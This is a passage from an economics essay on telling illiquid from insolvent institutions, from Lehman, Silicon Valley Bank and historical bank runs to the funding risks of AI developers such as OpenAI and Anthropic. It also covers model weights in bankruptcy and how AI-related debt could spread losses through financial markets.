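On these assumptions, Lehman could have been insolvent by more than $100 billion and still have had enough collateral, because the long-term bondholders would have absorbed the loss. In the middle row, they would recover 15 of their 115, a loss of 87 per cent. If all the creditors had shared the loss equally, each would have lost about 18 per cent. So Ball could be right that the Fed would have been repaid, and Money and Banking could also be right that the loan would have been unfair to other creditors. The law in 2008 did not require a borrower to be solvent.

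The record of what officials discussed also supports Ball. Before the bankruptcy they said little about Lehman's collateral and nothing about legal limits on lending. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that officials declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. He first cited a shortage of collateral on 7 October. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had kept quiet about the Fed's inability to help because disclosing it might have weakened confidence further. But when the commission asked how large the shortage was, he gave no figure.

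The Fed also lent between $20 billion and $28 billion to Lehman's New York brokerage for several days after the parent failed. It refused Lehman's London brokerage the same access, but granted that access to the London brokerages of three competitors a week later. Ball concludes that officials feared the politics of a bailout and underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do.

Ball's evidence makes it hard to believe that anyone measured Lehman's collateral carefully and found it too small. But he says we will never know the firm's long-term fate, and Goodhart and Lastra say the same about its solvency.

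### Silicon Valley Bank's bonds

Lehman's real estate was hard to value. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had put much of its money into government-backed bonds that were quick and easy to price, but it was still unclear whether the bank was solvent.

Suppose a bank bought a bond when interest rates were low. The bond has eight years left and pays 1.5 per cent a year on a face value of 100. Once investors can earn 4 per cent elsewhere, they will pay only about 83 for it. The bank can still hold the bond until it matures and collect the full 100 if its depositors stay and accept almost no interest. But if they leave and the bank has to replace their money at 4 per cent, it loses 2.5 a year for eight years. That is worth about 17 today, the same as the loss from selling the bond now. The bank's solvency therefore depends on whether its depositors stay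 and what it has to pay them.

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had losses of about $15 billion on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its reported capital of about $16 billion. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and by the morning of 10 March they had asked for about $100 billion more. These withdrawals and requests added up to over four-fifths of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

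The authorities then protected all of its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, and offered emergency loans to every other bank. Under a new programme, the Fed lent for up to a year against government-backed bonds at their face value. A bank could borrow 100 against the bond worth 83. If the bank failed before repaying, the collateral would fall 17 short, and the Fed would have to recover the rest from the bank's other assets. The Fed was trusting the borrower for that part of the loan, which Bagehot's test of the security was meant to make unnecessary. The Treasury promised up to $25 billion to cover losses.

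These loans let other banks pay depositors without selling bonds at a loss, but they did not restore the bonds' lost value. A bank that borrows at 4 per cent to hold a bond paying 1.5 per cent still loses 2.5 per cent a year.

### What happened in 3,984 bank runs

Silicon Valley Bank was among the banks most exposed to rising interest rates, and several studies found that such banks suffered most in March 2023. Correia and colleagues, who cite these studies, asked whether this was also true before the United States had deposit insurance. They used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Just over half of these runs, 2,074, ended without a failure. Earlier researchers had mostly studied failures, so they missed the runs that banks survived. Correia and colleagues also found 10,341 failures, and newspapers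 reported a run in fewer than a fifth of them.

The researchers had pre-run balance sheets for 1,280 of the runs, all on national banks, which had federal charters and published their accounts. They ranked banks by the measures that best predicted failure, such as how much past profit a bank had kept and how much it relied on expensive borrowing instead of deposits. Fewer than 1 per cent of national banks failed in an ordinary year. The table shows how much a run raised that chance.

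| Type of run | Rise in the chance of failure that year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 38 |
| Runs on the weakest tenth of banks | 59 |
| Runs on the strongest tenth of banks | about 10 |
| Runs caused by rumour or confusion | 11 |
| Runs caused by rumour or confusion, strongest third of banks | 0 |

Only 53 runs in the record were caused by rumour or confusion, and these come closest to the pure panic in Diamond and Dybvig's model. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and passers-by mistook it for a bank run. The First National Bank of Minneapolis had a run because newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis, which had closed.

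The few banks in this group that failed were weak or fraudulent. A false rumour started a run on a bank in Clovis, New Mexico, in 1924, but examiners then judged all of its assets doubtful, and depositors got back only 29 per cent of their money. The exact failure rate is uncertain, because 11 per cent of 53 banks is only about six. But the difference from other runs is large, since those raised the chance of failure by 40 percentage points.

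In the basic run model, a bank with good projects fails if enough depositors expect it to. Correia and colleagues find that strong banks did suffer runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but usually survived. This fits theories in which depositors cannot tell which banks are in trouble better than it fits the basic model. A run that followed another run in the same city was 14 percentage points less likely than other runs to end in failure, apparently because frightened people were withdrawing from healthy banks too. Runs were more likely to end in failure when many local businesses were failing, because the banks were losing money.

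The economic damage followed the same pattern. Lending in a city fell by more than 20 per cent after a run on a weak bank, but did not clearly fall after a run on a strong one. These findings are evidence against the idea that fear alone often destroys healthy banks and causes deep recessions.

This evidence is less of a problem for Rochet and Vives's version of the theory, in which the banks at risk are weak but still solvent. A bank in the weakest tenth may or may not be able to repay everyone. Correia and colleagues think that most of the banks that failed were insolvent, because their assets later sold for so little. They acknowledge that closing a bank can itself destroy value, and the Mississippi evidence suggests that this happened in 1930. The two studies are compatible if emergency loans mainly save weak banks that are still solvent.

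The newspaper study also helps to answer Goodhart. Given one national bank that failed within the year and one that did not, someone using their published balance sheets could pick out the failing bank about 87 per cent of the time. So an outsider could often tell weak banks from strong ones a year ahead. That is easier than deciding in one evening whether a particular bank is solvent, and published accounts also miss fraud and hidden losses.

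For most of the period studied, which ended as federal deposit insurance began, banks had little official help, but they had other ways to survive a run. In 28 per cent of the runs that did not end in failure, the national bank closed for a while and then reopened. Others borrowed from other banks or got new money from their owners. In about a tenth of runs, newspapers mentioned the local clearing house, an association of banks that could inspect a member and lend to it. Some strong banks received emergency loans privately, so the strong banks' survival does not show that a sound bank can manage without such loans.

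After the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, most runs ended with the bank failing. Correia and colleagues suggest that the Fed may have prevented runs on healthy banks, so the remaining runs hit insolvent ones, or may have replaced the private arrangements that used to save banks. Either way, the 38-point figure should not be applied to modern banks, which are backed by a central bank and whose depositors can withdraw their money within hours. The finding that weak banks were more likely to fail after a run is more likely to apply today, because it held in every part of the period.

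### Lending to banks that were about to fail

If accounts and supervisors can identify many weak banks ahead of time, a central bank could refuse to lend to the worst ones. *The Misuse of the Fed's Discount Window* (Schwartz, 1992) shows that the Fed did not refuse. A congressional committee obtained the records of loans made from January 1985 to May 1991 through the discount window, the facility the Fed uses to lend to individual banks. The records included 530 borrowers that failed within three years of starting to borrow.

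American supervisors rate banks from 1 to 5, and a 5 means a bank is extremely likely to fail soon. Of the 530 borrowers, 437 had a 5 and another 51 had a 4. Banks rated 5 stayed open for about a year on average, and one lasted 56 months. Sixty per cent of the 530 borrowers still owed the Fed money when they failed, a total of $8.3 billion. The Fed had lent $7.9 billion of this to banks already rated 5. Three months before failure, the total had been $18.1 billion.

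Schwartz asks why it should be difficult to tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one when supervisors have these ratings. Her figures on these loans are damning, but they cover only borrowers that failed. To judge how well the ratings identify insolvent banks, we would also need to know how many badly rated borrowers recovered. A bank that supervisors have rated 5 for months is also easier to judge than Goodhart's example of a bank that looked sound last week and needs money tonight. The Fed seems to have known that many of these borrowers were in deep trouble and lent to them anyway.

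Such loans give depositors, especially those with more money than the insurance covers, time to withdraw it before a bank closes, and part of the loss then falls on the deposit insurer. Schwartz wanted to abolish the discount window and have the Fed supply money only to the market as a whole. Congress chose a milder remedy in 1991, a law that requires the deposit insurer to close any bank that meets set conditions, except in extreme circumstances. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the law had worked very well. Its advantage is that supervisors assess a bank before a panic, when they have more time.

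### Why 2008 also needed capital

In 2008, too many institutions were weak at once for regulators to close them all. Money and Banking cites a New York University estimate that at the end of July, six weeks before Lehman failed, a steep fall in the stock market would have left American financial firms short of more than $900 billion in capital. That was more than the total capital of the 25 largest domestic banks. The estimate relies on share prices, so it includes some of the fear it is meant to explain. But Lehman was not among the ten firms with the largest shortages, so if the estimate is even roughly right, a loan to Lehman would only have delayed the crisis.

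In October 2008 Congress gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to deal with the crisis. The House had rejected the plan at first, but passed it after the stock market fell sharply. The Treasury began by buying $125 billion of shares in nine large banks. In November it agreed to put $40 billion of capital into AIG because the Fed's loan had not been enough.

Whoever provides capital to a bank does not need to know exactly how solvent it is, because capital absorbs losses. If Ball's range for Lehman is right, a $20 billion injection would have left it with between $18 billion and $33 billion of capital, enough to be solvent on any estimate in the range. If Cline and Gagnon are right, the shortfall was much larger than $20 billion, and the same injection would have been lost. The provider must still judge roughly how large the losses are, and has no collateral to fall back on if that judgment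 is wrong.

The Fed could not have bought the shares itself. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that before Congress acted, the Fed had "no ability to inject capital or to make guarantees". Schwartz traces this division of work to the 1930s. In 1933 Congress allowed a separate government agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, to buy shares in banks, but gave the Fed no such power. The next year Congress let the Fed lend working capital to ordinary businesses. It repealed this power in 1958, when the Fed's chairman thought it undesirable for a central bank to provide capital.

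The Fed explained its role in the same way during the pandemic. Powell (2020), then its chairman, said that April that it could not grant money to particular beneficiaries. A month later, in *Current economic issues*, he said that the Fed has "lending powers, not spending powers", and that decisions about costly support belong to elected representatives, who can tax and spend (Powell, 2020). Taxpayers are no worse off if a borrower repays a loan in full, but a loan that the borrower never repays transfers money from taxpayers to the borrower, as a grant would.

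The Treasury has sometimes agreed to bear the losses on the Fed's loans. When the Fed helped finance the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, the Treasury Secretary acknowledged in a letter that any loss would reduce the profits the Fed pays to the government. In 2020 Congress gave the Treasury money to back the Fed's emergency lending, so elected officials had approved some of the possible losses in advance. The Fed could then lend to businesses and local governments that it would normally leave to other lenders.

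Even so, Powell warned that "the passage of time can turn liquidity problems into solvency problems". A restaurant that closes for six weeks may need only a loan to cover its rent. If it stays closed for a year, it may owe more rent than it could ever earn back, and another loan would add to its debt. In the spring of 2020 nobody knew how long the closures would last, so even a lender with perfect accounts from every borrower could not have said which ones were solvent.

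## Is an AI developer that loses its funding illiquid or insolvent?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Google can pay for its models from its other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew on money from investors. If that money stopped, it would be hard to tell whether either company was illiquid or insolvent, because almost all of its value lies in income it has not yet earned. Few writers have applied the theory of bank runs to such companies, so most of the comparison with banks is inference.

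### A developer's balance sheet beside a bank's

An AI developer raises much of its money by selling shares. Unlike a bank's depositors, who can withdraw on any day, shareholders cannot ask for their money back. They can only sell their shares to somebody else or refuse to buy more, so they cannot start a classic bank run.

OpenAI's recorded assets are small next to its valuation. It ended 2025 with just over $50 billion of assets, almost half of it in cash, according to audited documents seen by Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. A few months later, investors valued the company at $852 billion, including the $122 billion they had just put in, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI财务数据*. Excluding the new money, they valued a company with about $50 billion of assets at about $730 billion. The difference rested on a forecast of how a business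 that took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion in 2025 would perform in the future.

AI developers' headline losses are a poor guide to their solvency. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, well above its operating loss of $20.92 billion, mainly because of a $41.55 billion non-cash charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible claims. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 for a similar reason. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a rise in the company's share price had increased the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the same six months.

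A developer's largest obligations are contracts to buy computing power in future years. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion including leases on chips, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It must pay much of this no matter how little customers use its models. Most customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. OpenAI's commitments come to about $600 billion by 2030.

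A bank's borrowers repay it on fixed dates, but its depositors can withdraw their money at any time. An AI developer has the opposite problem, because it owes money on fixed dates while its customers are free to leave. Anthropic can manage this mismatch for now, since by Mowshowitz's count it held $131 billion in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. But a developer with less cash could fail through lost sales alone, even if no creditor demanded early repayment.

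The developer would also have little to pledge for a loan. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, own most of the data centres and chips that the models run on, and the staff can't serve as collateral because they can resign. The main asset left is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. A lender could take a legal claim on the weights, but they earn money only with chips and staff to run them, and they lose value whenever a rival releases something better. Bagehot would have lent against a railway bond because other lenders commonly accepted it, but a frontier model has no ordinary market price that a lender could look up.

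### A bet on a forecast

A hypothetical developer has 30 in cash and loses 5 a quarter. It has signed computing contracts that would cost 200 to settle today. The table shows what happens under three forecasts of the present value of its future income, before those computing costs. The forecasts already include the quarterly losses, so the losses affect only how long the cash lasts.

| Value today of future income | Plus cash | Minus computing commitments | Result |
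|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 30 | 200 | Solvent by 90 |
| 170 | 30 | 200 | Exactly level |
| 120 | 30 | 200 | Insolvent by 50 |

At 5 a quarter, the developer's cash covers its bills for a year and a half under any of the three forecasts. If a planned funding round then fails and a supplier asks for a deposit of 25, the developer has enough left for one quarter. It is short of money under all three forecasts, and a loan of 20 would carry it for another year. Whether that loan would help a sound company or delay a failure depends on which forecast is right, and nobody can check that in the week of the emergency.

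The payments on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds were certain, and only the depositors' behaviour was in doubt. An AI developer's future income is itself uncertain, because it depends on how good the next model is, how good competitors' models are, and what price customers will pay. Better accounts would not show whether OpenAI's spending will prove a winning strategy, which Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, called the big unknown after the company's accounts leaked.

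Suppose a government puts in 50 for half of the invented company. If future income is worth 260, the company is worth 140 and the government's half is worth 70. If future income is worth 120, the 50 just covers the shortfall and the stake is worth nothing. The government breaks even on average only if the higher forecast has at least a 71 per cent chance of being right. It might accept worse odds to preserve something that has no market price, but then the payment is partly a subsidy.

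The suppliers could also cover the shortfall by accepting less than they are owed. A cloud company that expects its customer to fail may prefer smaller payments to none, especially if it can rent some of the capacity to others. If the suppliers cut their claims from 200 to 140, the developer is solvent by 10 even at the low forecast. The cloud companies and their lenders then bear the loss.

### A run without depositors

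For a developer, a run would mean that investors refuse the next round, suppliers demand cash in advance, or staff and customers leave. Each decision can depend on what people expect others to do. An investor who puts in 20 this year may get nothing unless somebody puts in another 20 next year, before the company earns a profit. If investors doubt that the second payment will come, it is sensible to refuse the first, even if the project would succeed with both. They are in a similar position to Rochet and Vives's fund managers, who had to guess whether others would renew.

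Suppliers are more like depositors because they can be paid first. Microsoft billed OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, and Zitron reports that OpenAI owed it $3.64 billion at year-end, or about two and a half months of bills. If a supplier stopped letting the company pay later, it would drain the company's cash just when cash was scarce, and other suppliers would have reason to ask for the same terms.

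OpenAI faced a run by its employees in November 2023 that was not caused by a lack of money. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, said it would hire Altman and offered jobs to his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

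Each employee who left would have given the others more reason to leave, much as depositors do in a bank run. Anyone who stayed would have held shares in a company without engineers, and investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Microsoft's offer also meant that employees had little to lose by leaving. A loan to OpenAI would not have kept them, because they wanted a different decision, which only the board could make. The letter was a threat and may have been partly a bargaining move, so it is uncertain how many would have left. Still, it shows how quickly a developer can come close to losing people it cannot replace.

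A run of this kind can turn illiquidity into insolvency. The invented developer has 90 to spare at the forecast of 260. If departing staff and customers cut the forecast by more than 90, it becomes insolvent, as the investors feared. A loan might prevent this if it arrives before they leave. After that, the loan would be secured on a company that no longer exists in the same form, which is how Bernanke described Lehman as its customers and staff left.

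### OpenAI's funding in December 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). According to a second Financial Times report, published on 1 December and summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI had secured about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, had extended the deadline for the rest, and planned to list its shares in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) had already reported that the listing was delayed until 2027.

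News reports give two figures for OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter, which differ because one leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites documents seen by the Wall Street Journal that show an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, cites the Financial Times for an operating loss of $13.5 billion. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) puts the share cost at $2.6 billion, which accounts for the difference.

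The smaller figure is closer to the cash going out, though an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. By that measure, the $11 billion secured so far would cover about one quarter's loss, and the full $20 billion would cover less than two. Adjusted losses for the second and third quarters totaled $21 billion, as much as the operating loss for all of 2025. But revenue grew faster than losses, so OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

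Landymore reports that investors are frustrated by how little they can see of the company's finances and worried by how fast it spends. In September OpenAI told them its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, would be $50 billion. A month earlier it had given a figure nearly $20 billion higher. For a company whose solvency rests on a forecast, that revision is like a bank's announcement of bad loans. Other causes had nothing to do with OpenAI. AI shares were falling, investors feared stricter regulation after the midterm elections, and Anthropic had just raised a very large sum by listing its shares. (Landymore gives $81 billion and Faisal more than $100 billion.)

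So far this looks more like a dispute about price than a run. Twenty billion dollars buys about 1.6 per cent of a company valued at $1.25 trillion. If nobody wants the shares at that price, OpenAI can halve it and give up about 3.2 per cent instead. A bank cannot do this with deposits, which it has promised to repay in full. A lower price makes employees' shares worth less and may persuade other investors that something is wrong, but a company that can still sell shares at some price is not yet illiquid. OpenAI's customers were not leaving either, and its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to its president, Greg Brockman.

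The published figures do not show how much cash OpenAI now holds. It began 2026 with a little under $25 billion and raised $122 billion early in the year. Its commitments are far larger than either sum, so its solvency depends on whether its future sales can pay for them. Investors who have bought shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion think those sales can cover the commitments by a wide margin.

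### The backstop dispute

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of government support a year earlier, when money was easier to find. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025, she said the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps government to help finance its data centres. Asked what government could contribute, she described a "backstop", a guarantee that would allow the financing to happen. The guarantee would make loans cheaper and let the borrower take on more debt for each dollar of its own money.

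Her reasoning depends on chips being weak collateral. Lenders do not know how long a chip will stay useful, so they lend less against it and charge more. A guarantee would move that risk to taxpayers, who would pay a great deal if the chips did not earn enough.

Friar withdrew the remark that evening. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories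 in the United States.

The argument continued, partly because OpenAI had asked for other help. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it had proposed extending a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and servers. In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Altman asking about the company's spending commitments and whether it expected taxpayers to cover them. A tax credit would put public money behind the same investments, but it lowers the cost of building and does not protect lenders if the builder fails, so it is not a backstop in Friar's sense.

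Supporters of a rescue can argue that without one the country would lose ground to China, that businesses and public agencies have built their work around the company's models, and that its failure would spread losses to suppliers and lenders. But if investors expected a rescue, that would encourage more reckless commitments.

Sacks's reply is convincing about customers, because most users of a developer that closes can move to a rival, and the rival can use the computing capacity the developer gives up. The reply is weaker if several developers lose their funding together, just as Bagehot's advice was weaker when unsound firms were more than a small minority. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 affected the whole industry. A healthy competitor also does not guard the failed company's weights.

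### What the Federal Reserve may lend on

The Federal Reserve's ordinary loans go to banks and similar deposit-taking institutions. To lend to anyone else, it normally needs section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the emergency power it used for AIG. Congress tightened this power in 2010, and the Fed may now use it only in unusual and exigent circumstances, through a programme with broad eligibility, and with the Treasury Secretary's approval. The Act excludes any programme set up to help a single company avoid bankruptcy, and the Fed's rules require at least five companies to be eligible, so a loan designed for OpenAI alone would be illegal.

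A programme for all frontier developers might reach five companies. It would still have to supply liquidity to the financial system and require collateral good enough to protect taxpayers from losses. The first requirement does not exclude ordinary businesses, many of which borrowed from the Fed in 2020. But the Fed's main lending programme for medium-sized companies that year based the maximum loan on the borrower's past earnings, so a company without earnings could get nothing. On the same terms, a developer losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue could not borrow.

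The law now also forbids lending to insolvent borrowers, but it defines insolvency much more narrowly than the word suggests. A company counts as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days, or if the Fed finds it insolvent for some other reason. The Fed may rely on a written certificate from the company's chief executive. It must also have evidence that the borrower cannot get adequate credit elsewhere.

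The invented developer could pass the first two parts at every forecast in the table, because it has been paying its bills. Those parts test whether a company has run out of cash, and reveal little about whether it owes more than it owns. Only the third part could show that a developer with future income worth 120 is insolvent, and the Fed would have to choose a forecast to apply it.

Capital would have to come from the Treasury, with authority from Congress. This has precedents outside banking. In 2020 Congress set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses important to national security. The Treasury lent $700 million of it to YRC, a trucking company, which had to repay the loan and also give the government about 30 per cent of its shares. In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. Officials could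 try something similar for an AI developer, but both deals were smaller than the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion that OpenAI made in one quarter.

### What a rescue could save

A developer's investors would like a rescue to save their shares, but the public has a stronger interest in some of the company's work. Security staff keep outsiders and dishonest insiders from copying the weights. Other teams watch how people use the deployed models, close the accounts of those who misuse them, and respond when a model behaves dangerously. Safety researchers know which faults they have found in a model and which tests they have not yet run, and much of that knowledge is not written down.

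Money can keep these people at work for a time by paying salaries and computing bills. Someone has to guard the weights whether the company's future income is worth 260 or 120, and guarding them badly could harm people who never invested in the company. Paying for this work can therefore make sense even when the company is certainly insolvent.

But a general rescue pays for much else. Of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, research and development took $19.18 billion and sales and marketing $5.73 billion. If a government replaced the lost funding without conditions, most of its money would probably go on training the next model and finding customers. It could require the company to maintain its security budgets and stop training, for instance, but a company forbidden to train new models would soon lose customers to those that do, which would lower the forecast that justified the rescue.

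Money also might not keep the right people. The staff in 2023 were ready to leave even though the company could pay them. Safety and security staff who had lost confidence in the management, or in the value of their shares, could find work elsewhere within days.

### Model weights in bankruptcy

In the United States, a developer that could not pay its debts would probably file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it settles with its creditors. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from seizing assets or collecting old debts. Like the bank that suspends withdrawals until its projects mature, the stay leaves creditors with nothing to gain by rushing to be paid first. Suppliers generally cannot cancel a contract just because the customer has filed, though the company must pay for whatever it uses after filing. The stay does not prevent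 staff from resigning or customers from leaving.

The weights belong to the bankrupt company's estate, along with its patents, equipment and claims on others. The company, or a trustee if the court appoints one, can sell the weights with the court's approval and must try to get as much as possible for the creditors. The highest bidder may be a careful rival or a company with poor security. A committee of government departments reviews foreign purchases of sensitive businesses, and the president can block them, but a domestic buyer with poor security would not face that check.

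Other companies may also keep rights to the models. If a bankrupt company cancels a licence to its trade secrets or copyrights, the law lets the licensee continue using them as long as it keeps paying. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run until 2032. So even if the weights are sold, some companies besides the new owner might still be allowed to use them.

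The law gives personal data some protection in a bankruptcy sale, so price is not the only consideration. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 holding the DNA data of about 15 million people, and the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect their privacy. A non-profit led by one of the company's founders bought the business that summer for $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policies. The Bankruptcy Code does not provide for a similar ombudsman to examine whether the buyer of a dangerous AI model can keep it secure.

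If nobody wanted to buy the weights, the danger would be neglect. A bankruptcy trustee may normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The Supreme Court limited this power in 1986, after the trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company abandoned contaminated sites and stopped the security measures that kept out intruders and prevented fires. The court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that reasonably protects public health or safety from an identified hazard. A court might extend this rule to weights that could help someone make a weapon, but it would need a law that identified the hazard. Deleting the weights would be safer, though creditors could object if a buyer had offered anything for them. Neither deleting nor selling the weights would recover a copy that someone had already taken.

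### An orderly wind-down

A planned closure could preserve most of what matters to the public without saving the shareholders. The company would stop training new models, keep the existing ones running while customers moved elsewhere, and retain its security and monitoring staff until a buyer took over or the weights were deleted. Judging by 2025 accounts, such a business could cover part of its costs. OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded the direct cost of providing its services by about $5.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, compared with $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models. Revenue would shrink as the models aged, and the computing contracts would have to be settled separately, so this could work for some months but not indefinitely.

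Suppose guarding the weights, monitoring the models and paying the staff involved would cost the invented developer 1 a quarter. That is 4 a year, compared with the 50 needed to make the company solvent at the low forecast. The real costs are unknown, because neither OpenAI's leaked accounts nor the published summaries of Anthropic's filing list safety and security separately. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be much cheaper than paying for every contract the company had signed.

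A government can pay for an orderly bankruptcy, as the US did for General Motors. When the carmaker filed on 1 June 2009, the Treasury lent it about $30 billion to keep operating. Within six weeks a new company, mostly owned by the government, had bought the factories and brands. The plants kept running, but the old shareholders lost almost everything. General Motors owned its factories, though, and few other employers were trying to hire most of its workers. An AI developer rents its data centres and employs people whom rivals want to hire. Before filing, it would have to offer them extra pay to stay, and they might leave anyway.

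The federal deposit insurer could take control of Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and reopen it under the insurer's management on Monday, but it has no such power over an AI developer. Congress gave it a similar power over large financial companies in 2010, but that law does not cover software companies. A failing developer's managers would therefore probably choose when to file for bankruptcy and how much cash to keep for the closure. If they hoped for one more funding round, they might spend the last of that cash on training.

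Large American banks have to write plans for their own failure. A developer's plan could specify who would guard the weights, which staff would stay, who could approve a buyer, and when the company would delete a model. The plan would also need money that managers could not spend on anything else and creditors could not claim, such as a trust funded while investors were still willing to pay. For the invented developer, setting aside 4 of its 30 in cash would shorten its life by less than one quarter.

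## Would central-bank money stop a financial panic set off by AI?

If a large AI developer failed, its cloud suppliers would lose a customer that had promised them years of payments. Those suppliers have borrowed from bond investors, banks and private funds, so the losses could reach people who own no shares in AI companies. AI could also cause a panic more directly if programs that trade or manage deposits for their owners all sold or withdrew money at once. A central bank could probably halt the forced selling in either case. But it could not make customers pay for a data centre's services, and it might not have time to decide who should get a loan.

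### Four trillion dollars of commitments

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the previous year's amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, those that rating agencies consider likely to repay. The AI industry as a whole, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

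The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. The figure covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). It includes leases, purchase contracts, guarantees and promises of backup funding as well as money already borrowed (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). It is not an estimate of losses. A company that has agreed to rent a data centre for ten years loses nothing if it can use the building profitably, and it may never have to pay on a guarantee.

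Hyperscalers often finance projects through special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own a single project. The vehicle borrows the money, and the hyperscaler supports it with a lease, a purchase agreement or a guarantee. Much of this support does not appear as debt in the hyperscaler's accounts, so investors find it hard to work out what the hyperscaler would owe if several projects failed.

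The financing is circular because one company can finance a project, supply its equipment and buy its services. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in a developer, the developer pays the 10 to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends 8 of it on the chipmaker's chips. The cloud company has 10 in new revenue and the chipmaker has 8 in new sales, but all of that money came from the chipmaker. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its sales.

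A fall in share prices alone need not start a panic. In the week before the Bank published its findings, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value (separate from the other $4 trillion figure), and prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but the Bank saw little effect on other markets. Unlike shareholders, lenders can demand their money back when their loans fall due, and the industry depends on them more each year. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that large technology companies had so far paid for most AI infrastructure from their own cash flows and share sales, but that borrowing was rising fast. Breeden (2026) concluded in *Agents of change* that a fall in AI asset prices could therefore do more damage to the financial system than before.

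### From one developer to the bond market

An invented example shows how a loss might spread. A cloud company wants a data centre that costs 200. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, puts in 40 of its own money and guarantees up to 30 of the vehicle's debt. A credit fund lends the other 160. An AI developer signs a lease that would cover all the costs, but then fails, and the best tenants available will pay rent with a present value of only 110.

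| Who bears the loss of 90 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cloud company, on its stake in the vehicle | 40 |
| Cloud company, on its guarantee | 30 |
| Credit fund | 20 |

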